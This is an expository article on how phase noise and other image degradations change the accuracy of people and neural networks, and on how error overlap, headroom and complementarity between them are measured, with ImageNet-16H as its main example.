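# How image noise changes the accuracy of people and neural networks, and whether their errors complement each other

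## What is measured when people and networks classify noisy images

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one category from a fixed list. To compare human and machine vision, researchers give people and neural networks the same photographs and count how often each picks the right category. Clean photographs are not much use for this because both get nearly all of them right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports about 96% accuracy for both on ordinary pictures. So experimenters degrade the images, often by adding noise. A noise sweep repeats one classification task at several strengths of the same degradation. It shows how fast each side's accuracy falls and whether people and networks fail on the same pictures, in which case there is little point in asking both.

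In a common version of the task, a classifier (a person or a network) gets one degraded photograph and picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing is right 1 time in 16 on average, so the baseline for every result, called chance accuracy, is 6.25%. A classifier that scores only 30% under heavy noise is still right almost five times as often as random guessing.

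An image-classifying neural network is a program that turns the pixel values of a picture into one score per category. It does so through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training nudges those numbers, over a very large set of labeled photographs, toward values that give the correct label a higher score. The usual training set is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 fine-grained classes, including many individual breeds of dog. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into class probabilities, which are positive numbers that add up to 1:

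$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the network's answer.

Using such a network on a 16-category task requires grouping its 1,000 classes into 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues average the probabilities of all the classes in a category. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) adds them instead, for its own set of object labels. When an image is so noisy that the probability spreads evenly over all 1,000 classes, adding favors the category with the most classes, while averaging favors none.

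A probability for each class carries more information than a label alone. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, show a noisy picture of a bear that a person labeled "dog". The network gave "bear" a probability of 0.86. This probability is the network's confidence, which may not match how often the network is right. Calibration is the match between the two. Networks tend to be overconfident, and correcting for this lowered the 0.86 to 0.78. It is impractical for a person to give 16 probabilities for every picture, so experimenters usually collect a label and perhaps a rough rating of how sure the person is.

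### Why accuracy is not enough

Whether two classifiers are worth using together depends on which images each gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose each labels the same 100 noisy images and gets 80 right. The second classifier adds nothing if both fail on the same 20 images. But if they fail on none of the same images, at least one is right every time, and someone who always knew which one to trust would score 100.

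| Errors in common | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Error overlap | Score with perfect choosing | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 points |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% | 96% | 16 points |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 points |

Error overlap, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. It doesn't depend on which wrong answer each one gave, so a person who calls a bear a dog and a network that calls the same bear an oven still overlap on that image. The lowest value in the table is 60%, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images must both be right on at least 60%. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 64% of images and both wrong on about 4%, for an overlap of 68%. Raw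 overlap therefore means little without a correction for chance, and the corrected measure is called error consistency, or κ.

Headroom is the share of images that the better classifier gets wrong and the other gets right. It is the most that accuracy could rise above the better classifier's by choosing between the two answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write it as $\min(\Omega, R)$, where $\Omega$ is the share of items that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and $R$ is the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong.

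The equal accuracies in the table hide something. $\Omega$ and $R$ together make up all the non-overlapping images, and the difference between them is exactly the difference in accuracy. It follows that

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{1 - \text{overlap} - \text{accuracy gap}}{2}.$$

If a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, a network classifies 60 correctly, and they share no errors, their overlap is 50%, lower than any in the table. But the person makes only 10 errors, so the network can correct at most 10, half as many as in the table's top row. Part of the low overlap comes from the network being less accurate. This matters when comparing results across noise levels, because noise may reduce the person's and the network's accuracy by different amounts.

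Shi and colleagues measured the accuracy of people and models on a different kind of task, 3,957 questions that involve, among other things, spotting deceptive or unsafe behavior by AI systems. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would therefore give 78.0%, 12.7 points more than the model alone. But across 260 configurations, which also included a second model and people who had AI assistance, the best actual rule for choosing between sources in each configuration averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

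Headroom is therefore an upper limit on the gain from combining two classifiers, and it can exceed what any rule for choosing between their answers could achieve. Two classifiers that guess at random and independently among 16 categories have a headroom of 5.9 points, because one sometimes guesses correctly when the other doesn't. No rule could achieve this gain, since nothing distinguishes a correct guess from a wrong one.

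Combining the answers of a person and a network can also beat the ceiling set by perfect choosing between them, because the combined answer can be right when both are wrong. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) use a toy case of 25 decisions in which the AI errs on 13, the person on 15, and both on 5. Perfect choosing cuts the AI's 13 errors to 5. They call the 8 rescued cases "inherent" potential, which is the same as headroom. They call the other 5 "collaborative" potential, because only an answer that neither side gave alone could fix them. A fixed rule can find such an answer without any discussion between the two sides if it uses the network's whole list of class probabilities. Say a person answers "dog", while a network puts 0.50 on cat, 0.40 on bear and almost nothing on dog. If people mistake bears for dogs far more often than they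 mistake cats for dogs, the sensible merged answer is "bear".

### Two meanings of complementarity

A human–network pair combines one person's answer with one network's answer to the same image, using a fixed rule. Researchers use different criteria for calling a pair complementary, so it is easy to misread one study by applying another's criteria.

The more common condition is that the pair is more accurate than its better member alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tests for this under the name "complementary team performance", and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it as a central formalization in the field. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call it synergy and split it into two inequalities, one for beating the person and one for beating the machine.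 The split is useful because, according to Hemmer and colleagues, many studies show that a team beats the person but often don't compare it with the AI. If a person scores 70%, a network 85% and the pair 80%, the pair is more accurate than the person but less accurate than the network alone.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, ask for more. In their definition, the human–network pair has to beat a pair of people and also a pair of networks:

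$$A_{HM} > \max(A_{HH}, A_{MM}),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the merged answer, $H$ stands for a human and $M$ for a machine. The reason is that merging almost any two imperfect classifiers tends to help a little. If a person and a network each score 80% and their merged answer scores 88%, the mixture looks like a success. But if two networks would have reached 90%, the gain came from having a second opinion, and a human one was not even the best available. The name for this condition here will be complementarity over like pairs. A sensible rule for merging two people's answers does no worse than one person, and likewise for networks, so a pair that meets it will normally be complementary in the common sense too.

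Even studies of the same data use different conditions for complementarity. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the images that Steyvers and colleagues had collected, but defined complementarity in the common way, as a team beating either teammate alone. By that definition, pairs of networks were also complementary. Under heavy noise, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues were mainly interested in whether adding a person improves a team of one or two networks. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, who later co-wrote the 2022 paper, had compared their human-network combinations with the person alone and the network alone.

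High accuracy does not guarantee either condition. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how the errors of a person and a model must correlate for a combination to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet those conditions on forecasting questions. Shi and colleagues compared the accuracy that different pairs could reach with a perfect choice between their answers. On held-out test questions, this ceiling was 78.1% to 79.1% for a human committee with one AI model, and 74.9% for two AI models. They did not find a way to reach these ceilings, but there was more to gain from adding people than from adding the other model.

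### The ImageNet-16H dataset

The running example from here on is ImageNet-16H, a dataset that Steyvers and colleagues collected. It starts from 1,200 ImageNet photographs, 75 in each of 16 classes: five animals (bird, cat, dog, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (clock, keyboard, bottle, knife, oven and chair). The researchers made four distorted versions of each photograph, 4,800 images in all, using phase noise, which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up an image. The largest shift allowed, ω, was 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees, depending on the version.

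The human data are 28,997 classifications by 145 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At least six people classified each image, and they rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Each person classified only 200 of the 4,800 images, about 50 at each noise level, so the "person" in a human–network pair is whichever rater got that image. The data are good for describing a typical participant but not any particular one, so Steyvers and colleagues fit a single set of parameters to everybody.

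The study used five networks already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. Each has four versions that differ in the amount of fine-tuning, meaning further training on the noisy images: none, part of one pass through them, one full pass, and ten passes. For every stimulus, each of the resulting 20 networks outputs a probability for each of the 16 classes. The researchers wanted the networks to vary widely in accuracy so that they could see what happens when a network is less accurate than the person it is paired with and when it is more accurate.

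Kerrigan and colleagues say the photographs came from ImageNet's test set, but Yáñez and colleagues say they came from its training set. If Yáñez and colleagues are right, the networks had already trained on clean, labeled copies of these pictures, an advantage that no human participant had.

The networks are also old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and the newest design, DenseNet, from 2016. The 40 classifiers that *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* sampled in 2026 include vision transformers, a later family of designs, and the best of the 40 correctly classifies 88.9% of ImageNet's validation images. The accuracies in ImageNet-16H are therefore a poor guide to how well a current network would classify noisy images. Researchers still use the data, though. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used 80 of the images, along with VGG-19's answers to them, in an experiment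 on how people use AI advice at work.

In the dataset, people and networks classified exactly the same images, and their accuracy differed sharply on some of them. Steyvers and colleagues show a handful of images that at least four of the five networks classified correctly but at most one of six people did, with all six people reporting low confidence. They show others that all six people classified correctly with high confidence but at most one network did. These examples are hand-picked extremes, but both sets include bears, so the difference is not only that networks are good at some categories and people at others.

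How often such splits happen, with one classifier right and the other wrong, should depend on the noise. With almost no noise, the better classifier makes few errors for the other to correct. If it is 96% accurate, the headroom is at most 4 percentage points. With so much noise that both are guessing, both make many errors and neither can reliably correct the other. Between these extremes, adding noise creates more errors that a partner might correct, but it also makes the partner less reliable, and it may reduce one's accuracy much faster than the other's. Varying ω from 80 to 125 tests whether a person and a network become more or less useful to each other as noise increases.

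## Choosing the kind of noise and its levels

Heavy phase noise dissolves the objects in a photograph into cloud-like shapes while leaving its overall contrast the same. No common camera fault does this, and the result doesn't look grainy like a picture taken in a dark room. But phase noise suits a noise sweep because a single number, ω, sets its strength, and it is easy to calculate how much of the original picture remains at each value of ω.

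### How phase noise works

Any digital image is a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern covers the whole image with evenly spaced light and dark stripes, and has its own spacing, direction, strength (how much the light stripes differ from the dark ones) and phase (where the stripes fall). Phase is an angle. Shifting it by 180 degrees swaps light and dark, and shifting it by 360 degrees moves the stripes one full period, back onto themselves. The Fourier transform turns pixels into the strength and phase of each pattern, and its inverse turns these back into pixels.

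For their phase noise, Steyvers and colleagues cite Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. That recipe has four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to get the strength and phase of every pattern.
2. For each pattern, draw a random shift between −ω and +ω, with all values equally likely, and add it to the phase.
3. Leave every strength as it was and rebuild the image with the inverse transform.
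4. Set any pixel that has come out darker than black or brighter than white to black or white. In the 2018 experiment this changed only 0.038% of pixels.

Independent shifts mostly damage edges. A sharp edge exists only where many coarse and fine patterns change from light to dark at the same place, and the shifts move these changes to different places.

Suppose a pattern with strength $A$ and phase $\varphi$ shifts by a random angle $\delta$. Trigonometry splits the result into two parts:

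$$A\cos(kx+\varphi+\delta) = A\cos\delta\,\cos(kx+\varphi) - A\sin\delta\,\sin(kx+\varphi).$$

The first part is the original pattern, still in its place but multiplied by $\cos\delta$. The second is a copy displaced by a quarter of a period, which is as likely to go one way as the other and so averages to zero. The average share of the original that survives is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2\omega}\int_{-\omega}^{\omega}\cos\delta\,d\delta = \frac{\sin\omega}{\omega},$$

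with ω in radians. Since the strengths don't change, whatever does not survive in place turns into random texture. Contrast energy, which is proportional to strength squared, divides between the two: if a share $s$ of each pattern survives, the original keeps $s^2$ of the energy on average and the texture gets $1-s^2$.

| ω (degrees) | Surviving share of each pattern | Energy left in the original | Energy of original ÷ energy of texture |
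|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | no texture |
| 80 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 95 | 0.60 | 36% | 0.56 |
| 110 | 0.49 | 24% | 0.32 |
| 125 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.16 |
| 180 | 0.00 | 0% | 0 |

The same increase in ω therefore adds more difficulty at some levels than at others. Going from 0 to 15 degrees removes about 1% of each pattern, while going from 80 to 95 removes about 10%. The four levels of ImageNet-16H lie on the steepest part of the curve, where each 15-degree step removes 10 or 11 percentage points. But less of the pattern is left each time, and the ratio of original to texture nearly halves at each step.

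These figures are calculated from the definition, not measured on particular photographs. Most of the contrast in a natural photograph comes from a few coarse patterns, so if the noise happens to change those patterns only slightly, one picture can be much easier to recognize than another at the same ω.

### How much phase noise people tolerate

Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, flashed two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds. One contained an animal and the other showed a landscape, plants or rocks, and people had to say which had the animal. Both photographs had the same amount of phase noise, at one of eight levels from 0 to 180 degrees. Thirteen people viewed black-and-white pictures and 13 viewed color ones, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

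People's accuracy was close to 100% at 90 degrees and still above 75% at 120. At 180 degrees, where no phase information is left, it was just above 50%, the chance level for two options. Color raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points. These percentages don't carry over to ImageNet-16H, where chance is 6.25% and people have to name the object instead of spotting an animal. Still, they suggest why a sweep might start as high as 80 degrees, because less noise than that hardly affects people's accuracy.

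To test whether phase noise is harmful only because it weakens the original patterns, Wichmann and colleagues repeated the task with photographs whose contrast they had reduced instead. People did better with these than with phase-noise photographs that supposedly kept the same share of the original. The researchers concluded that phase noise does extra damage by breaking up edges and object boundaries. This fits the calculation above. A faded photograph contains only the original, whereas phase noise also covers it with random texture that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

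The matching was slightly off, though, because the researchers estimated the surviving share as the cosine of the average shift instead of the average of the shifts' cosines. At ω = 90, the average shift is 45 degrees, which gives about 0.71, but the exact value is 0.64. By the exact formula, a photograph at 50% contrast corresponds to phase noise of about 109 degrees, but they compared it with 120. The real difference between fading and phase noise is therefore somewhat smaller than they reported.

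At 180 degrees, people still did slightly better than chance, though they had only the pattern strengths to go on. A picture full of vertical trunks keeps strong vertical stripes even after its phases are randomized. Networks may be better than people at using this remaining information. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features*, asked 68 people and three networks to classify animal silhouettes after removing the finer components of the outlines. When the researchers instead kept those components at their original strength but randomized their phases, people did slightly worse and the networks did significantly better. The two transformer networks lost part of this gain when the strengths were made uninformative too. The result is only suggestive here, because the components describe an outline rather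 than a whole photograph, and the five networks in ImageNet-16H are of an older, convolutional type. Still, it is a reason to doubt that phase noise removes the same information for people and networks.

### Other ways to degrade a photograph

Most of the obvious alternatives resemble something that really happens to pictures.

| Degradation | What it does | What it destroys | Closest real fault |
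|---|---|---|---|
| Phase noise | Shifts every wave pattern by a random amount | Edges and outlines, at all scales | None in common use |
| Additive pixel noise | Adds an independent random number to every pixel | Fine detail first, then larger shapes | Sensor grain in dim light |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns randomly chosen pixels black or white | Those pixels completely; the rest stay intact | Dead pixels, transmission errors |
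| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbors | Fine detail; coarse shapes survive | Poor focus, camera shake |
| Reduced contrast | Moves every pixel toward mid-gray | Very little, until rounding merges shades | Fog, haze |

Additive noise affects fine detail first because it is equally strong at every scale, while photographs have most of their strength in coarse patterns. Pixels also have a limited range, so strong noise pushes some of them to pure black or pure white. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the photographs to 30% contrast to make room for the noise, but 17.2% of pixels still hit those limits at their second-strongest level, and 44.4% did at the strongest. At that point additive noise has partly turned into salt-and-pepper noise, so raising the level changes the kind of damage as well as the amount. This matters for networks in particular, since one trained on either kind of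 noise can fail on the other.

Reducing contrast loses detail because pixel values are rounded. Without rounding, multiplying the pixel differences back up would restore the picture. At 1% contrast, the lowest level in the 2018 experiments, a standard image file has only three or four of its 256 shades of gray left. People were also 2.68 percentage points more accurate on low-contrast pictures when the researchers saved them as PNG files instead of JPEGs, which are more heavily compressed.

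Sensor grain and blur are clearly better than phase noise for predicting how a person and a network would do with pictures from a cheap night camera. For studying complementarity, it also matters how unequally a degradation affects people and networks. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* compared people with three networks, all of which are also in ImageNet-16H. People had a small lead on phase noise and reduced contrast but a larger one on additive noise and blur. A wide accuracy gap leaves less room for a combination of the two to beat the more accurate one, so phase noise is a relatively favorable setting for finding complementarity, and a positive result with it might not hold for grain.

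The choice is harder for newer networks because, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen plenty of noise, blur and compression. Good accuracy on such images may therefore reflect familiarity rather than an ability to cope with something new. To avoid this problem, Li, Klein and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Phase noise is probably also rare on the web because it is unrealistic, but it was not one of the six.

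The kind of noise makes a large difference even for recent models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that Gaussian pixel noise (random values drawn from a bell curve and added to the pixels) lowered accuracy more than motion blur or a glass-like distortion. Such rankings could change with different noise levels, because there is no common scale for comparing amounts of blur and pixel noise.

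### Setting the range

A sweep should run from levels where both classifiers do well to levels where at least one is in serious trouble. The extremes themselves are of little use for comparing errors, and some arithmetic shows why. Take 1,200 images and two classifiers whose errors are independent:

| Accuracy of each | Errors by each | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 48 | 2 | 1,106 |
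| 75% | 300 | 75 | 675 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | 1,125 | 1,055 | 5 |

If a person and a network are each 96% accurate, chance alone would produce about two shared errors. Six shared errors could reflect a real similarity or just a few badly labeled photographs. At 75% accuracy, there are enough shared errors to tell whether the similarity is real. When both are guessing, they make many errors, but their few correct answers are due to luck.

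Too little noise is easy to recognize in the data: accuracy barely changes from one level to the next. Too much noise can be harder to spot, because a network that can't recognize anything doesn't necessarily guess at random. Geirhos and colleagues checked for this by measuring the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of answers that go to category $j$. With equal numbers of pictures in 16 categories, a classifier that uses all the categories equally often scores 4 bits. One that gives only two answers, half the time each, scores 1 bit. People's answers stayed spread more or less evenly as the noise grew, while all three networks increasingly favored a few categories. A network that answers "bottle" every time still scores 6.25%, but it gets every bottle right and everything else wrong. Its errors are perfectly predictable, and they say nothing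 about which pictures are hard.

Confidence doesn't always reveal the problem either. Under additive noise, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels. In the yes-or-no task of *What do your logits know?*, noise made models switch their answers from "Yes" to "No", which pushed accuracy toward 0 instead of the 50% expected from guessing. Much of that drop is a change in the default answer, so accuracy alone might overstate the loss of vision.

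Two common ways to deal with the extremes are to test the noise levels beforehand and to discard bad levels afterwards. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models, checked both ends of its noise range before running any model, to make sure that the weakest noise mattered and the strongest left the evidence readable. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), the benchmark model-vs-human leaves out a few conditions in which human accuracy fell below a threshold. This rule depends only on human accuracy, so it can keep a condition in which the network alone is guessing.

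A classifier may also score at chance on a picture that is still recognizable, because it can't use the information that is left. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on their distortions, the hardest levels of which were set so that either people or a standard network would be at chance. The large network's average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs covered in stickers. Much of the information was still there, though the network may have relied on cues that no person would use.

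ImageNet-16H covers only the middle of the scale, with no clean pictures and nothing above 125 degrees. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), a later experiment, kept the same four levels and added 0, 140, 155 and 170 degrees. At 170, only about 6% of each pattern remains. The experiment used 256 photographs and gave each one a single noise level, which leaves only 32 per level. If one batch of 32 happens to contain harder photographs, the result looks like an effect of noise. This can't happen in ImageNet-16H, because every photograph appears at all four levels. But if people and networks are most useful to each other at 140 degrees, for example, ImageNet-16H won't show it.

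### The same noise or the same accuracy

The remaining choice is whether to show people and networks the same noise, as ImageNet-16H does. Their accuracies then usually differ, which makes other differences between them, such as in confidence, hard to interpret, because these might only reflect that the task is harder for one of them.

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, instead used different noise levels for people and networks. Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 under two levels of additive noise. The researchers then adjusted both levels for each of four kinds of network until its accuracy roughly matched the human average. For their own network, RTNet, they drew the noise values for easy and hard images from intervals 2.1 and 4.1 units wide. For another network, BLNet, the widths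 were 0.55 and 1.2, though part of this difference may come from how the networks scale their input. Matching accuracy let the researchers test whether the networks resembled people in other ways, such as taking longer over hard digits or being less confident when wrong.

Matching accuracy by giving people and networks different noise levels removes the difference that a study of complementarity needs to measure. A person and a network working together see the same picture at the same noise level, and the gap in their accuracy at that level partly determines whether they help each other. Different noise levels also mean that they classify different images. If a person misreads a lightly degraded 7 and a network misreads a heavily degraded version of it, they have not failed on the same picture.

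Some comparison is still possible because the underlying digits are the same. Rafiei and colleagues correlated people's accuracy on each digit image with the networks' accuracy on it. RTNet's correlation with individual people was 62.5% as high as the correlation between one person and the rest of the group, while BLNet's was around zero. These correlations show whether people and networks find the same originals difficult, but measuring how often a network would be right on the exact image a person got wrong requires showing both of them identical pixels.

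Showing people and networks identical pixels takes some care. In half of the 2018 experiments, people saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels while the networks got only the central 224 by 224. The researchers corrected this for the other half, including phase noise. *Geometric Parrots* stores the noisy copies before the experiment, so that every model gets the same file, and uses the same pattern of grain at each strength. An experimenter could also keep the pattern of phase noise the same across levels by drawing one random number between −1 and 1 for each wave pattern and multiplying it by ω at each level. Then a picture wouldn't become easier at a higher noise level just because of a luckier draw.

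Researchers can also bring the accuracies of people and networks closer together without changing the pictures, by choosing a more or less fine-tuned version of the network. With the ImageNet-16H data, they can roughly follow the other design by comparing a person's answers at 95 degrees with a network's answers to the same photographs at 80 degrees.

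## Measuring accuracy at each noise level

On ImageNet-16H, people make fewer errors than neural networks when the noise is light and more errors when it is heavy. Kerrigan and colleagues measured this with two of the five network designs, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, after fine-tuning both on noisy images. In the table, a network's lead is people's error rate minus the network's, in percentage points.

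| ω (degrees) | People's errors | VGG-19's errors | GoogLeNet's errors | VGG-19's lead | GoogLeNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 14.5% | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| 95 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 17.2% | +1.5 | −3.1 |
| 110 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 19.1% | +7.5 | +3.9 |
| 125 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 27.1% | +17.7 | +12.7 |

People's error rate roughly quadruples from the lightest noise to the heaviest, while each network's about doubles. If error rates change at a constant rate between the measured levels, VGG-19 becomes more accurate than people at about 86 degrees and GoogLeNet does at about 102. VGG-19 makes slightly fewer errors at 125 degrees than people do at 110, although the ratio of original image to random texture is only half as high at 125 degrees.

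All the results come from the same 1,200 photographs, and an error rate of 11% measured on that many has a standard error of about 0.9 points. VGG-19's deficit of 1.1 points at ω = 80 and its lead of 1.5 points at ω = 95 could therefore easily be due to chance. The leads at ω = 125 are far too large to be due to chance.

In a human–network pair, the person is more accurate at ω = 80, and headroom is at most 10.0%. At ω = 125 the network is more accurate, and headroom for a person paired with VGG-19 is at most 22.1%.

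### Training on noisy images

Much of the networks' lead comes from training on noisy images. Kerrigan and colleagues started with networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on another 261,168 pictures, each with a random amount of phase noise between 0 and 130 degrees, a range that covers all four test levels. Each network processed about 13 million noisy images in fifty passes through these pictures, which took about six hours, while each person in the human experiment classified 200 images.

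Steyvers and colleagues compared different amounts of fine-tuning on noisy images, from none to ten passes. AlexNet was still weak after one full pass, even at ω = 80. They name only some fine-tuned versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet161 as more accurate than people, and only at high noise levels, so apparently no network beat people without training on noisy images. This fits the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people were slightly more accurate on phase noise than three networks trained only on clean photographs.

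GoogLeNet is not among the networks that Steyvers and colleagues name, but the version that Kerrigan and colleagues trained beat people by 12.7 points at ω = 125. The design and the test pictures are the same, so the difference is most likely due to the longer training.

Training can reverse the ranking for other distortions too. LAION-C, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes an artificial distortion that redraws a photograph as short vertical strokes. At its strongest level, people were more accurate than every network in the main comparison. A large vision transformer got 19.4% of these pictures right. After fine-tuning on pictures with the same distortions, it got 90.0% right, while the best person averaged 55.3% across all five levels, including the easy ones.

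Such training is probably unfair in a study of whether networks see as robustly as people do, because it lets the network practice on the exact distortion in the test. But someone who wants a network to be a useful partner for a person has good reason to train it on the kind of images it will get, though the benefit may not carry over to other images. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, mention their earlier work, in which networks fine-tuned on one type of distortion did not easily generalize to others. They also point out that people bring their own experience of blurred and noisy scenes to such a test. This is a weaker argument for training networks on phase noise, which people rarely see outside a laboratory.

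Fine-tuning can also remove the need to convert ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 categories. Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one that has 16 outputs, so the network learned the categories directly. Without this step, a network's accuracy can depend on whether researchers add or average the class probabilities within each category. Suppose a network is given a noisy image of a bear and assigns a total probability of 0.30 to 100 dog breeds and 0.10 to four bear species. Adding the probabilities gives "dog" (0.30 against 0.10), but averaging them gives "bear" (0.025 against 0.003).

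### An early result in favor of people

Dodge and Karam found that people were more accurate than even fine-tuned networks at telling apart ten breeds of dog in images with blur or additive noise. They recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded one who got only 8% of the clean practice pictures right. The other 14 averaged 92.9% on those pictures, about as accurate as the networks.

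The test used 200 photographs, half with blur and half with noise, at five strengths each. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 40 to 200, on a scale where pixel values normally go from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The researchers went as high as 200 because people in preliminary tests still did well at 100.

The three networks were VGG16, Inception version 3 and ResNet-50. The researchers tested each in its original form and after separate fine-tuning on noise and on blur. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy, but it stayed well below people's on both distortions. People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, and the networks' fell faster under noise.

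The amount of training data may explain why fine-tuning put networks ahead on ImageNet-16H but not here. Dodge and Karam set aside 25 training photographs per breed, 250 in all, and seem to have used these for fine-tuning as well. Kerrigan and colleagues used about a thousand times as many. The type of noise and the task also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that more data would have closed the gap.

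The conditions also made the task easier for people. They had no time limit and spent a median of six seconds on each clean practice picture. They had looked through all the training photographs beforehand, and during the test they could view the examples of any breed beside the distorted picture.

A less obvious advantage comes from the order of the pictures. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest distortion. If the person named the breed correctly, the researchers assumed that the same person would also recognize all the milder versions and did not show them. Otherwise a milder version appeared later. This prevents people from recognizing a distorted picture because they have already seen a clearer one, but it also rewards lucky guesses. A person who guesses at random among ten breeds has had five tries by the mildest of the five levels, and the chance that at least one was right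 is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

The networks went through the same procedure but may have gained less from it, because the original versions gave mostly one or two answers at high distortion. Some of the human lead at the milder levels could therefore come from the scoring. This does not affect the strongest level, which everyone saw first.

### Testing conditions for people

Viewing time varies widely between experiments. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* describes one in which it ranged from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Participants chose among 50 objects in more than 200,000 trials, and the researchers measured a picture's difficulty by the shortest viewing time people needed to recognize it. They found that common test sets consist largely of pictures that people recognize quickly. Larger networks improved considerably on the easy pictures but less on the hard ones.

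A short presentation tests what people see at a glance, while a longer one also gives them time to work out ambiguous shapes. A network gets no comparable extra time unless its design allows for it. Short presentations should therefore favor networks, but networks have not always won under these conditions. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw noisy or blurred objects from eight categories for only 100 milliseconds and still beat the networks of the time. Once a person recognized a more distorted version of a picture, the experiment skipped the milder versions.

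Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another 2 seconds to answer. People first practiced on 90 pictures, half clean and half distorted. The practice distortions differed from those in the test to keep people from adapting to the test, whereas fine-tuning deliberately adapts a network to it. Participants earned a bonus for each block of 60 pictures in which they did well.

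Even without noise, whether people or networks are more accurate can depend on which people are tested and under what conditions. Ho-Phuoc asked 60 students to classify the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each student classified 1,000 pictures without a time limit, and their average accuracy was 93.9%. Kerrigan and colleagues used answers to the same pictures from Mechanical Turk workers, who were right 95.4% of the time. One of the networks in that study scored 95.0%, which is higher than the students' average but lower than the workers'.

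Differences between individuals can be even larger. According to Ho-Phuoc, the best-known human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1% with five guesses allowed per picture, comes from a single person who classified 1,500 pictures. A second person, who classified 258, had an error rate of 12%. A network with an error rate of 8% would therefore seem worse than people if compared with the first person, and better if compared with the second.

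The number of answers per picture matters as well. ImageNet-16H has at least six human answers to each picture, but the human error rates in the table describe one person answering alone. At ω = 110, one person is right on 77.0% of images and VGG-19 on 84.5%. If people's errors were independent, at least two out of three people would be right on

$$3 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 + 0.77^3 \approx 87\%$$

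of images, and a majority vote would put people ahead again. Real people often find the same pictures hard, so the actual gain from voting would be smaller.

Measured accuracy also depends on how split votes are handled. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can name the distortion in a picture instead of the object. Its breakdown of human accuracy uses the majority answer of three people and counts only pictures on which at least two agreed. This probably overstates human accuracy, because pictures that divide people tend to be hard. Even so, the majority correctly named white noise on only 6 of 16 pictures.

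A study of complementarity should test people and networks under conditions similar to those in which they would work together. If a person will have ten seconds per image and the network can train on similar images beforehand, a test that gives people 100 milliseconds and uses a network without that training does not measure how well the two would complement each other.

### Newer networks and current models

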